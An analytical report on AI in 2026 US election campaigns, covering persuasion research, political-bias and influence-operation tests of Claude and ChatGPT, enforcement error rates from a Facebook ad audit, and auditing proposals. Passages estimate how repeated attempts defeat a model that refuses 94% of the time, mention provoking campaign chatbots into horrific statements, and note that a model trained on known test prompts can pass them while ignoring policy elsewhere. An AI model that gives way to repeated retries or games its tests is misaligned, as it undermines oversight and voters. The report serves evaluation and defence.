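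If all 100,000 voters had completed the conversation, as participants in an experiment do, the gain would have been 10,000 votes. The actual gain could be even lower, because people who reply to a candidate's text may already support that candidate. But texts cost little to send, and a few dozen votes can decide a state legislative seat.

Campaigns also want people to donate and vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behavior as well as on opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in typed conversations, as in campaign texting. The paper warned that campaigns with the most capable AI could beat rivals who have a stronger case or more talented advocates.

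However, voters may resent the approach. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), researchers asked people in the US and UK to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue on which they disagreed. People reacted more negatively when the campaign used AI and, separately, when it tried to persuade them. The participants only imagined being contacted, but the finding fits Santalucia's remark that his clients are reluctant to talk publicly about the tool.

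Some of the objections come from the texting industry. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, told NPR he does not think it is ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters, even with a disclaimer. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressive groups, worried that a chatbot could give false information or that users could provoke it into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. Both firms compete with the AI vendors, but Rifkin's concern is easy to test before an election, and a developer could require the test.

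OpenAI prohibits these chatbots, while Anthropic allows them if they disclose that they are AI. North Dakota and California require the disclosure in the first message. Like AI labels on written messages, the disclosure probably does little to reduce persuasion, since participants in Lin and colleagues' study changed their opinions even though they knew they were talking to an AI.

### Tests for political bias

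When a voter uses an ordinary assistant, the developer's main safeguard is to train it not to take sides. During training, Anthropic rewards Claude for treating different political views with equal depth and rigor, and it repeats this principle in the instructions that accompany every conversation on Claude.ai. Before releasing a model, the company measures how consistently and impartially it responds to prompts expressing views from across the political spectrum. In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

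A model that wrote four paragraphs in favor of a wealth tax and one sentence against it would do badly on this test. Anthropic has published its method and prompts, so others can check the scores. Anthropic chose the test prompts rather than drawing them at random from real conversations, so a score of 96% does not mean that 4% of users get a biased answer.

The test also measures balance, not accuracy. A model could give each side four good paragraphs but include two false statistics in one answer and none in the other. This is a practical concern because Lin and colleagues found that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to the facts. Those chatbots were arguing for a candidate, and an assistant answering a neutral question may behave differently. A developer could find out by fact-checking its model's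 answers and reporting the error rate for each side.

OpenAI announced an evaluation of political bias in fall 2025. Bernard noted that the announcement claimed GPT-5 had improved on earlier models but acknowledged that it could still follow the company's principles more closely. OpenAI's 2026 election statement describes the company as a leader in such evaluations but gives no scores. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default "with the user in control", so a user can still ask for a one-sided argument. This makes sense for a debating student, but it means that a test of default answers will not cover everything people read.

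An assistant can also pick up bias from the web. Anthropic asked its models more than 600 questions about the midterms to see whether they would look for current information, and Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. Searching helps with questions about a candidate who entered the race last week, but not if the top result is a fake local news site that a campaign set up to influence chatbots. Velez and colleagues thought that biased sources might have a larger effect than the secret instructions they tested.

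These tests would not reveal a later change to a model's instructions, the kind of change Velez and colleagues imitated. They recommend independent audits, because outsiders could record what a chatbot says to persuade people. An auditor might ask ten assistants the same 500 questions every week and publish the answers. This would be the closest equivalent to an ad library for the assistants' own answers, without exposing users' conversations. It could miss bias that appears only after months of chatting with one person, so some test accounts would need a chat history.

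### Tests with influence operations

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude will help with an influence operation. In simulated conversations, a user follows the tactics of a real operation step by step, for example by asking for fake personas and then for posts in their names. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. Anthropic ran the tests without the monitoring and instructions it adds after release, so the released product may score better.

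A persistent user could still get past a model that refuses 94% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request will tend to refuse similar ones, and repeated tries might alert Anthropic's investigators. Even so, a refusal rate has to be considered together with the developer's ability to detect repeated attempts.

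In Anthropic's tests of whether models could run an operation on their own, the most capable models did far better with the safeguards off. The results without safeguards better indicate what a stolen model, or an open-weight model of similar ability, could do.

Both kinds of test measure what a model will do for an operator, but not whether its posts reach an audience. A model could create 50 fake accounts and complete every task without the accounts gaining any followers. A simulation can't easily measure reach, so developers also need evidence from the platforms where the posts appear.

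### Persuasion as a safety risk

Large developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of these abilities, alongside cyberattacks, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In August 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion. GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were not more persuasive than human writing overall, but they did better in three of 12 comparisons.

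OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. The revised version focused on severe harms that were measurable, new, and either sudden or irreversible. The company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. The new category covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

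The difference affects when a company has to act. Under a framework like Google DeepMind's, a model that scores high enough in testing needs safeguards before release. Under its revised approach, OpenAI relies on its usage policy and the people who enforce it after release. It therefore depends more on its ban on scaled campaign messaging than it did in 2024.

Both approaches have reasonable arguments in their favor. An election can't be rerun easily, so a company that waits for evidence of misuse may act too late. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that prompting and extra training, which customers can often do themselves, could add more persuasion than a tenfold increase in a model's computing power. A test before release may therefore miss much of what the model can do later. A threshold based on conversations people are paid to have would also ignore how many voters would ever have such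 a conversation. Velez and colleagues recommend measuring how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use, which a developer can do only after release.

### Whether to answer voters

The surest way for a developer to avoid steering voters is to have its model decline election questions. Google began restricting Gemini's replies to such questions before the 2024 elections and sent users to its search engine instead. By June 2026 it had partly reversed this. In a quick test, Bernard found that Gemini and the search engine's AI Mode answered election questions, while Google's default search still omitted AI answers on elections. OpenAI chose a narrower restriction in 2024. ChatGPT would discuss politics, but OpenAI tried to keep it from expressing preferences or recommending candidates, even when users asked. Bernard also cited a report that xAI's chatbot would readily endorse candidates.

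Some voters do want recommendations. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) described people using AI to research their ballots and even choose candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Taylor, a liberal Democrat, asked Claude about the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude first gave her links to voter guides. She wanted to keep the Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the general election, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman advanced.

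Such requests are rare. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, which would be around 25 of the 250,000 conversations Anthropic analyzed. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice. But it found that political use rose by about 20% in states with May primaries, so demand grows around elections, when the answers matter most.

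The case for silence is strongest when one company serves a large share of the electorate. A newspaper that endorses a candidate competes with other newspapers, and readers know its leanings. A slight preference in a popular assistant would bias millions of private conversations in the same direction, and few users would compare their conversations with other people's.

The case against silence is strongest in small races. A voter can find plenty about a Senate candidate without AI, but the only information about a school board race may be in two questionnaires and the minutes of a meeting. Suppose a voter is choosing between two school board candidates, one of whom has promised to keep the district's small schools open. The table compares three policies a developer might adopt.

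| Voter's question | No AI answers on elections | Facts but no recommendations | Recommendations based on the voter's priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is the deadline to register? | Links to other sites | The date, with an official source | The date, with an official source |
| What have the candidates said about closing small schools? | Links, if any exist | A summary of both positions | A summary of both positions |
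| I want the small schools to stay open. Who should I vote for? | Links, if any exist | A summary of both positions | The candidate who made the promise |
| Who should I vote for? | Links, if any exist | An offer to compare the candidates | A question about what matters to the voter |

Accuracy matters more than neutrality for questions about deadlines and polling places, and developers can get the answers from election authorities or groups that work with them. In the month before the 2024 election, about a million ChatGPT responses referred people to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic worked with the nonprofit Democracy Works to get this information.

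Withholding the candidate's name achieves little when the voter has one clear priority, because anyone who reads the summary can work it out. The risk grows when the voter also cares about property taxes and teachers' pay, because the model then has to decide how much each issue counts and could favor one side without saying anything false. Its advice to Taylor also depended on judging which candidate had the better chance of keeping Pratt out. A developer that allows recommendations could have the model state the weights or the polls it relied on, so the voter can disagree with them.

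Both OpenAI and Anthropic count refusals to discuss political topics against a model in their bias tests. Bernard questioned this, since it isn't obvious why a refusal shows political bias. A model that refuses every question about candidates favors nobody directly, though it may help incumbents whose names voters already know. A model that summarizes one candidate's record but refuses to summarize the opponent's is biased. A developer can separate the two cases by asking the same question about every candidate in a race and reporting both the total number of refusals and the difference between parties.

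## Finding violations and measuring enforcement errors

A company that restricts campaign use has to detect violations, and it can err by treating a permitted ad or request as a violation (a false positive) or by missing a violation (a false negative). AI developers have published little about how often they make either error. The best measurement for a platform is Le Pochat and colleagues' audit of Facebook, which examined 33.8 million ads from July 2020 to February 2021.

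### How the audit counted mistakes

Facebook required advertisers to declare their own political ads. It then checked for undeclared ones twice, before an ad ran and while it was running. The researchers could study only the second check, because ads that Facebook rejects before they run never appear in its public library.

The researchers tracked pages in 71 countries that had run at least one known political ad. Facebook's official data feed left out ads that nobody had identified as political, so they copied each page's active ads from the website of Facebook's ad library about once a day. Fourteen days after first seeing an ad, they checked whether Facebook had since marked it as political.

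Facebook had flagged 72,678 undeclared ads in this way. To estimate how many of these flags were wrong, three of the researchers checked a random sample of 300 flagged US ads against Facebook's definition of a political ad and judged that 166 (55%) were not political. At that rate, 40,191 of all the flags would be false positives and 32,487 would be correct.

Missed violations were harder to count, since nobody could read the millions of ads that Facebook had not flagged. The researchers relied on a rule that candidates, parties and other political figures must declare every ad they run, so an undeclared ad from one of their pages was a violation whatever its content. The researchers identified these pages using lists of registered committees and candidates, and the categories that pages had chosen for themselves. They found 116,963 undeclared ads that Facebook had missed.

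| Undeclared ads | Political | Not political |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook flagged the ad | 32,487 | 40,191 |
| Facebook did not flag the ad | 116,963 | Not counted |

Precision, the share of flagged ads that were political, was 0.45 (32,487 of 72,678). Recall, the share of political ads that Facebook flagged, was 0.22 (32,487 of 149,450). Cybersecurity for Democracy, the New York University group that worked on the audit, combined the two kinds of error in its *Summary of findings* and reported that Facebook made the wrong decision on 83% of the ads in the three numbered cells.

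Both figures are rough. The researchers could not agree whether 69 of the 300 sampled ads were political, and the calculation counts all of these as correct detections. They agreed that 65 others were political, so precision could be as low as 22%. The recall figure compares detections on all pages with misses on only the clearly political pages. On those political pages alone, Facebook caught 6,010 of 122,973 undeclared ads, or about 5%.

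The first check may have worked much better. Facebook said it had rejected about 3.3 million US ad submissions before the 2020 election because the advertisers had not completed its authorization process. Some advertisers may have submitted the same ad several times, so that number can't simply be added to the detections.

Advertisers had declared more than 96% of the political ads in the audit, so Facebook had few left to detect itself. AI developers don't ask ordinary users to declare political work. A developer that restricts campaign use therefore depends almost entirely on detection, which Facebook did badly.

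### Five causes

Le Pochat and colleagues attributed the errors to five weaknesses. One was that Facebook's software apparently ignored obvious signs of who the advertiser was, even when the advertiser had listed its page as belonging to a politician or political organization. The researchers recommended supplementing automated review of each ad with simple rules based on the advertiser.

Violations also had few consequences. The 75 pages with the most flagged ads all kept advertising. After Facebook caught them, 22 declared more of their ads, but 12 of them soon lapsed. Another 48, mostly news aggregators, hardly declared any. Only 3.3% of pages with a flagged ad later disappeared from Facebook, compared with 7.2% of all pages in the study, so Facebook evidently seldom removed a page for failing to declare ads. Monitors in Hungary saw the same leniency toward repeat violators five years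 later.

The political ad pause after the 2020 election made matters worse. More than 1,000 US pages that had previously run only declared political ads kept advertising but stopped declaring their ads as political. Facebook caught just 3% of the ads that five of the worst offenders ran after the election. Some of these pages sold T-shirts with political messages.

Enforcement was also inconsistent between countries. On pages in political categories, 0.85% of US ads were neither declared nor detected. According to Cybersecurity for Democracy, the figure was 34% in Argentina, 37% in North Macedonia and 45% in Malaysia. Facebook's software may have been weaker in some languages or built without local political knowledge. But these rates also depend on how many advertisers declared their ads. American political advertisers usually did, and Facebook caught fewer than 4% of the ads they didn't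 declare.

The fourth weakness was an unclear policy. Facebook's rule covered social-issue ads that "seek to influence public opinion", and the researchers often disagreed about which ads did so. Ambiguity can't explain every mistake, though. Of the 166 false positives in the sample, 73 advertised ordinary products or services, and the researchers often couldn't tell why Facebook had flagged them. They attributed only six to a probable word match, such as an ad for a shop called Mayors. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes an ad from a news app that only gave a county's latest COVID-19 case count.

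The last weakness was that if Facebook missed a political ad, the ad disappeared from the company's public library when it stopped running, so outsiders could find the mistake only if they had saved a copy.

### The Washington Post's tests of ChatGPT

In March 2023 OpenAI prohibited campaign materials aimed at specific demographics. Engadget reported that in August of that year, The Washington Post asked ChatGPT for a message "encouraging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump" and for a case to persuade a city dweller in their 20s to vote for Biden. ChatGPT wrote both immediately. The first promised economic growth, jobs and a safe environment for the reader's family. Each request named a candidate and a demographic group, so these were about the easiest violations for a filter to detect.

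According to Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics*, OpenAI was then building a classifier (software that sorts text into categories) to flag requests for large volumes of campaign or lobbying text. A classifier based on volume might still have missed the Post's single messages. Kim Malfacini of OpenAI told the Post that the company wanted to avoid accidentally blocking permitted work, such as disease prevention campaigns and marketing for small businesses.

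The Post tested ChatGPT again between July and September 2026 for the article *ChatGPT bans campaigns from using AI to make ads. They're doing it anyway*. In these tests, ChatGPT sometimes wrote the fundraising email and sometimes refused. Chatbots generate text partly at random, so they can accept a borderline request on one attempt and refuse it on another. OpenAI may also have changed the model or its filters between attempts.

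Sending each prompt once is a poor test of enforcement. A tester could send each prompt 20 times over several days and report how often the model refused. If the model refuses half the time, a determined campaign would need only two attempts on average, so the rule would barely slow it. A volunteer who gives up after the first refusal would get no help from the tool.

The newspaper also reviewed campaign finance filings and found 39 congressional candidates who had paid OpenAI. Gueorguieva and colleagues had found 14 in earlier races, but the two searches covered different candidates and periods, so they don't establish a trend. A payment is not evidence of a violation, because OpenAI permits much of the work a campaign office does.

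Two of the 39 candidates listed advertising as the use. Those entries are better leads, although a treasurer might also write "advertising" for brainstorming slogans, which OpenAI permits. OpenAI could have matched the public filings to its customer records and looked at those two candidates' accounts first. That would still miss campaigns whose use of AI doesn't show up in the filings.

### Anthropic's 600 prompts

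Anthropic's results look far better. Anthropic reported that on its April 2026 test of 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.8% of the time, which corresponds to one mistake in 600 responses.

These scores differ from the Post's findings partly because the rules differ. Claude mainly has to recognize deception and similar abuses, while ChatGPT has to judge volume and audience, often from a single request. Claude might do worse under OpenAI's rule.

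A perfect score on 300 prompts also leaves some uncertainty, because a model that wrongly refused 1% of legitimate requests would still answer all 300 about one time in 20. The prompts may be easier to handle than real misuse. Anthropic based them on how people talk to Claude about elections, but the same models scored 90% to 94% when simulated users pursued an influence operation over several turns.

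The 600-prompt test measures the model's replies, but Anthropic's April statement gives no error rates for the classifiers and investigators that flag accounts as suspicious.

### When violations are rare

Half of Anthropic's test prompts were harmful, but almost none of the requests a chatbot receives are. When violations are rare, a system can be right nearly all the time and still produce mostly false alarms. If the audit's other undeclared ads were nonpolitical, Facebook classified about 99.5% of all the undeclared ads correctly, yet more than half of its flags were wrong.

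Suppose an AI developer uses a classifier to screen a million conversations, of which one in 50,000 breaks the election rules, the rate Anthropic found in its September 2026 sample from Claude.ai. The classifier catches 99.8% of violations and wrongly flags 0.2% of permitted conversations. These percentages are only illustrative and apply Sonnet 4.6's overall score to both kinds of decision.

The million conversations would then include 20 violations, and the classifier would catch practically all of them. It would also flag 0.2% of the other 999,980 conversations, or about 2,000. Only 20 of the 2,020 flags would be correct, which is a precision of 1%. In general:

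precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Here *b* is the base rate (the share of all conversations that are violations), *r* is recall, and *f* is the share of permitted conversations that the classifier flags. When *b* is much smaller than *f*, most flags are false alarms, even with perfect recall.

A developer can raise precision with the same classifier by using it where violations are more common. In the same September sample, about 0.5% of US conversations concerned elections or voting. The second row of the table covers the case where the developer can pick these out perfectly and they contain every violation. The third row covers a hypothetical group of accounts already under suspicion, in which one conversation in ten is a violation.

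| Conversations screened | Violations | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 of all kinds | 20 | 20 | 2,000 | 1% |
| 5,000 about elections | 20 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 1,000 from suspicious accounts | 100 | 100 | 2 | 98% |

The first step will make mistakes too. A filter for political subjects would discard a request for "five hundred friendly texts about the Tuesday event", which could be campaign work even though it doesn't mention an election. The base rate is also uncertain. If Anthropic's September analysis missed four violations in five, as Facebook did, the true rate would be five times the measured rate, and precision in the first row would rise to about 5%.

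A better classifier would help, but a developer would struggle to prove that it was good enough. For half the flags in the first row to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one permitted conversation in 50,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would need to test it on roughly 150,000 permitted conversations with no false alarms.

*Mapping Compliance* (2025), a paper on the EU's election rules, asks how many false positives and false negatives are acceptable in identifying political ads. The answer should depend on what happens after a flag. If a flag only triggers a second, more careful check of the conversation, 2,000 false alarms per million may be acceptable. At three minutes each, human reviewers would need about 100 hours to read them. If each flag suspends an account, the developer would punish up to 2,000 innocent users to stop at most 20 violators.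 The harm from refusing a single request falls between these two cases, because the user can usually rephrase it.

### What platforms and developers can detect

Because platforms distribute messages and AI developers help write them, they have different evidence of a violation.

| Evidence | Ad platform | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The finished ad | Prompts, attached files and drafts |
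| Person or group responsible | The advertiser's account and the declared payer | The user's account, or only the vendor's account if the campaign uses a vendor |
| Payment | Spending on each ad | A subscription or usage bill that covers many tasks |
| Audience | The targeting and the people who saw the ad | Whatever the user mentions |
| Purpose | A guess based on the ad | Sometimes a plain statement in a prompt |
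| Scale | The number of ads and views | The number of requests and texts, but not how many the campaign sent |

Users can be very candid in their prompts. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) described a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. From those reports, OpenAI inferred a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. A platform might have found some of the resulting posts, but it would not normally receive the operation's internal reports.

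A developer may also have to look outside its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that started with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed think tank in Israel. Its website contained copied and misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts promoting the think tank. The prompts were only part of the evidence, because the deception also depended on a website and a false location.

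An honest campaign that breaks OpenAI's ban on scaled messaging is harder to recognize than either of these operations because its staff don't hide their identities or invent an institute. The best clue is a long run of similar requests from one account, which a developer may miss if it classifies each request separately.

### What threat reports leave out

OpenAI publishes reports on many of the operations it stops. In June 2026 it announced that it had banned China-linked accounts that used ChatGPT to write comments and make cartoons about US tariffs and data centers. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reported that the operations did not appear effective. Reports like OpenAI's help platforms find related posts and show other developers what to look for.

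OpenAI's reports on influence operations can't show how good its detection is. If a company reports two operations this year and four the next, influence operations may have doubled, or the company may have become better at finding them. OpenAI's count of 250,000 refused requests for images of politicians had the same weakness. A report that describes only confirmed operations also leaves out users the company investigated or banned by mistake.

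A developer could estimate how many violators it misses by comparing its own list of violators with someone else's. Suppose a platform's investigators find 40 operators who used ChatGPT to create fake personas, and OpenAI had already banned 10 of them. OpenAI would then estimate that it catches 25% of such operators. This estimate assumes that the two searches were independent. But both companies will find careless operators more easily, so the real share would probably be lower.

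Threat reports could also state whether each investigation began with the company's monitoring or an outside tip, and how long the operator used the service before the ban. Numbers of appeals and restored accounts would give a rough minimum for false positives, because many people who lose an account never appeal. In the Facebook audit, the company later reversed its decision on 1,413 ads, a small fraction of those the researchers thought it had flagged wrongly.

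### OpenAI's war room

On October 28, 2026, six days before the midterms, news organizations reported that OpenAI had opened an Election Operations Center. According to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026), the center would stay active until all votes were counted. Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of civic and strategic risk, said it would bring the company's teams together to respond quickly to emerging problems and enforce its policies. In *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*, Parks (2026) described the center's focus as preventing violations by users and rogue behavior by OpenAI's own models.

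Facebook had set up a similar war room before the 2018 midterms, and Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, called the approach "an old playbook". The approach addresses a real problem, because enforcement often comes too late. Half of the flagged ads in the Facebook audit were active for less than two days, but together the flagged ads had already received more than two billion views. Facebook probably identified another 49,263 ads only after they had stopped running.

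Speed matters even more for a developer that acts after the model has produced something. Suspending an account the next day doesn't stop its owner from using the 500 texts they have already copied. A war room can help if a state official reports a fake recording in the morning and the developer can trace it, close the account and alert platforms by noon, but it can do little about campaign emails sent during the summer.

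Quick decisions can also be bad ones, as when Facebook blocked Biden campaign ads in the last week of the 2020 race. A developer could record the time of every report, the decision, and whether anyone later reversed it. After the election, it could publish the totals and have people who did not make the original decisions review a sample. Without such records, a company can't say whether its war room made good decisions.

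### Identity checks

Knowing that an account belongs to a campaign would make detection easier, because bulk political messages are much more common among campaign accounts than among all users. It would also help a reviewer tell a civics student from a campaign. The Facebook audit is somewhat encouraging, since only 0.17% of ads from US organizations that had verified themselves with a federal election registration number were neither declared nor detected.

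But the organizations deserve most of the credit, because they declared nearly all their ads themselves. Of the ads they didn't declare, Facebook caught 40 and missed 1,035, although it knew who the advertisers were. An AI developer could make the same mistake by asking for a committee's number when the committee opens an account, then never using that number to decide which requests to review.

Vendors complicate this because one account can carry requests for dozens of clients. The developer could require vendors to attach a client number to each request and use those numbers to count the messages written for each campaign. It would have to check some of the numbers against the vendors' contracts, because a vendor could avoid a limit by dividing one campaign's requests among several false clients.

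### What an audit of a developer would need

The simplest way to audit a platform from outside is to submit test requests. *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021) describes how six people tried to place 238 ads on Facebook before the 2018 midterms. The ads were permissible but easy to mistake for political ones, such as notices about Veterans Day events and national parks. Facebook wrongly blocked 10, or 4.2%. The researchers also tested Google, which blocked none. Because they submitted no real violations, this could mean either that Google was more accurate or that it enforced little. A test needs both permissible and violating requests, as Anthropic's has.

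Researchers can test chatbots in this way without a developer's permission. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quoted an Atlantic report on one such test, in which several chatbots made realistic pictures of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox. OpenAI announced its rule about turning such scenes into cartoons 11 days after that article. These tests show what a model will produce, but they can't measure how many real violations a developer catches.

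Volunteers can provide real examples. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020) describes a system that collected ads from Facebook users during Brazil's 2018 elections and used a trained model to pick out political ones. Of 38,110 ads, it found 835 that looked political but that nobody had declared or detected. Chatbot users could similarly donate conversations in which a model wrongly refused their requests. Campaigns that break the rules would be unlikely to volunteer, so donated conversations would be more useful for finding wrongful refusals than missed violations.

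Auditors would need access to the developer's records to estimate both errors. They could estimate precision from a random sample of flagged conversations, but to estimate recall they would also have to look for violations among the conversations the developer did not flag. At Anthropic's rate of one violation in 50,000 conversations, they would have to read about 1.5 million to find 30. If all the violations were in conversations about elections, and auditors could search only those, they would have to read about 7,500.

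They could also use the Facebook auditors' shortcut of starting with known political users. For OpenAI, these might be the 39 candidates whose payments appear in public filings. OpenAI could find their accounts, remove the names and let auditors count how many bulk campaign messages its systems had caught. The result would probably overstate OpenAI's detection rate, since campaigns that report the payments are easier to identify than those that use a staff member's personal account.

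Several people should label each sampled conversation using the developer's written rule, and the auditors should report how often they disagreed. If trained reviewers can't agree on whether a fundraising draft counts as "scaled", a better classifier won't solve the problem. The auditors would also need each account's history, because an email that is harmless alone may not be harmless as one of four hundred. Other necessary information includes the dates on which the developer changed its models, filters and rules, and separate results for each language and country.

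Auditors could keep only totals to protect users' privacy, but the developer should not choose which conversations they see or be able to block publication. Le Pochat and Edelson argue that broad access to platforms' ad data should be mandatory, comparing it to the transparency governments already require for food safety. A law for AI developers could give vetted auditors a similar right without making the conversations public.

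More than one group should audit enforcement. *Facebook Ads Monitor* warned that campaigns might learn to exploit the ads that a single auditing system misses. Similarly, if developers train a model on a well-known set of test prompts, even unintentionally, it could comply with the policy on those prompts but not on others. Auditors should therefore keep some prompts secret and replace them before each election.

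## Checking the effect on incumbents and challengers

A rule can apply to every campaign and still help some candidates more than others. Critics of limits on political ads usually worry that they protect incumbents. US incumbents seeking re-election win around 90% of the time, according to VoxEU's *Social media, political donations and incumbency advantage*, and they get more news coverage and endorsements than their opponents. A challenger often has to pay to become known. When Twitter announced its ban on political ads, the libertarian magazine Reason (2019) defended such ads as "a powerful balancing tool" that lets voters know a challenger exists.

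The argument works only if challengers rely more than incumbents on cheap online ads and have more trouble replacing them. Both seem to be true in many small American races, but they aren't true everywhere.

### Candidates who advertise only on Facebook

Travis Ridout of the Wesleyan Media Project and his co-authors compared the Facebook and television ads of nearly 7,300 candidates in the 2018 US elections. About 6,000 advertised only on Facebook, just over 1,000 used both, and 242 used only television, according to Washington State University's *Facebook political ads more partisan, less negative than TV*. A ban on Facebook ads would have left more than 80% of these candidates without ads on either medium.

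Television advertising is a poor fit for small races. A station may reach a dozen state house districts, so a candidate pays to advertise to many people who can't vote for her. On Facebook, she can spend $200 on ads shown only in her own district. Fewer than 10% of state legislative candidates bought television ads in 2018, while nearly 40% bought Facebook ads. Challengers for these seats were more likely than incumbents to advertise on Facebook.

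The pattern was weaker in bigger races. Candidates for governor and the US Senate spent, on average, over $1 million more on television than on Facebook. Across all offices, incumbents leaned more toward television than challengers did, but the difference was small and could be due to chance. The study covered only who bought ads, so it doesn't show how many votes the ads won.

### From Twitter's ban to Georgia's runoffs

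Critics of Twitter's ban expected it to hurt newcomers and candidates in small races. But Quartz's *Campaigns aren’t worried about Twitter’s political ad ban* pointed out that many small campaigns bought their digital ads from Facebook and Google. The campaigns that used Twitter most were larger. On the day of the announcement, a reporter for Yello's *Twitter just announced it will ban political ads* searched Twitter's ad library and found that Democratic campaigns had each spent hundreds of thousands of dollars, and some more than $1 million, while Donald Trump's account had run no ads in the previous week. The ban therefore seemed to hurt the sitting president's challengers more than it hurt him. However, the Democrats were also competing with one another for a nomination, which gave them more reason to advertise that autumn.

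Twitter's ban on political ads didn't apply to free accounts, which seem to help newcomers most. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Social Media Is Shaping Political Campaigns* describes a study of politicians who joined Twitter. Within a month of joining, they had raised additional money equal to 1–3% of what a traditional two-year campaign would raise, and almost all of the gain went to newcomers. No study appears to have measured whether the ad ban changed any election result.

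Facebook's and Google's restrictions in 2020 affected many more campaigns. For their Duke University study, *The Only People Who Got Hurt Were the Small Guys*, Brennen and Perault (2021) interviewed 22 candidates, strategists and other professionals, and compared ad spending with earlier elections. The title comes from an interview with a North Carolina candidate.

Large campaigns prepared for Facebook's freeze on new ads in the final week by uploading spare ads for different scenarios. A strategist who worked for both large and small campaigns said the small ones uploaded only one or two. Rich campaigns could also move money to automated ad exchanges, which place ads on many websites and streaming services. Matching a voter list to users on these exchanges could take weeks, compared with hours on Facebook, and a small campaign usually needed an agency to buy the ads.

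Brennen and Perault use Wally White's campaign as an example of one with little room to adapt. White, a Democrat running for the North Carolina Senate, raised $19,287, while the Republican incumbent, Phil Berger, raised $2,094,345. White worked without an agency and spent $2,268 on about 65 Facebook ads. He learned of the freeze only because a nonprofit was helping him. Berger could also reach voters without paying, since his Facebook page had nearly 130,000 followers and White's had 220. With so much less money, White would almost certainly have lost anyway. His race illustrates the burden on a small campaign well, but it isn't evidence that the freeze changed a result.

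The study's wider findings are also tentative. Brennen and Perault concluded that the bans "likely" hurt poorer campaigns more than wealthier ones, and Democrats more than Republicans. But they interviewed 13 Democrats and only six Republicans, and their federal spending data left out money that went through ad agencies, which could be as much as 93% of the total.

Georgia's two Senate runoffs came closer to a direct test, because both Democratic challengers faced Republican incumbents during the post-election pause. Facebook ads were unavailable to the campaigns for about six of the nine weeks between the general election and the runoffs on January 5, 2021. The DSCC, the Senate Democrats' campaign committee, complained in *It's December but Facebook and Google still refuse to lift harmful ad bans* that the pause favored the incumbents. It warned that candidates couldn't use the platforms'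 ads to tell people about the December 7 voter registration deadline, which passed before either company lifted its pause.

Democrats also thought they had more to lose from the ad ban. They relied more than Republicans on small donations from digital ads, according to Roll Call's *Social media ad ban hampers Georgia Senate runoff efforts* (2020). Tara McGowan, founder of the progressive group ACRONYM, argued that the right could reach people without buying ads because it had more partisan media outlets, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Facebook Extends Ad Ban, Which Has Dems Worried About Georgia Runoffs*.

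Both challengers won, but they might have won by more without the pause, so the result doesn't prove the pause was harmless. The races were also too well funded to be a good guide to small campaigns. Advertisers spent over $450 million on them, according to The Markup's *In Georgia, Facebook’s Changes Brought Back a Partisan News Feed* (2021). Raphael Warnock's campaign, the biggest Facebook advertiser that December, spent only $1.2 million there.

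During the pause, campaigns and their allies tried Snapchat, streaming services, Georgia blogs and local influencers. One consultant told Brennen and Perault the disruption was a "blessing in disguise". But a Democratic strategist said nothing could replace Facebook for raising money. Some uses of Facebook ads were much harder to replace than others, even for the richest campaigns.

### Why spending limits can help challengers

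Research on limits to total campaign spending often finds the opposite. The most careful test comes from Brazil, where a 2015 law capped spending in mayoral elections. Candidates could spend up to R$100,000 (about $30,000) or 70% of the most any candidate in the town had spent in the previous election, whichever was higher. The law adjusted the two kinds of cap for inflation over different periods, which accidentally gave some very similar towns quite different limits. The new cap was about R$108,000 in towns where the top spender had spent just under R$142,858 in the previous election, and about R$134,000 where the top spender had spent slightly more.

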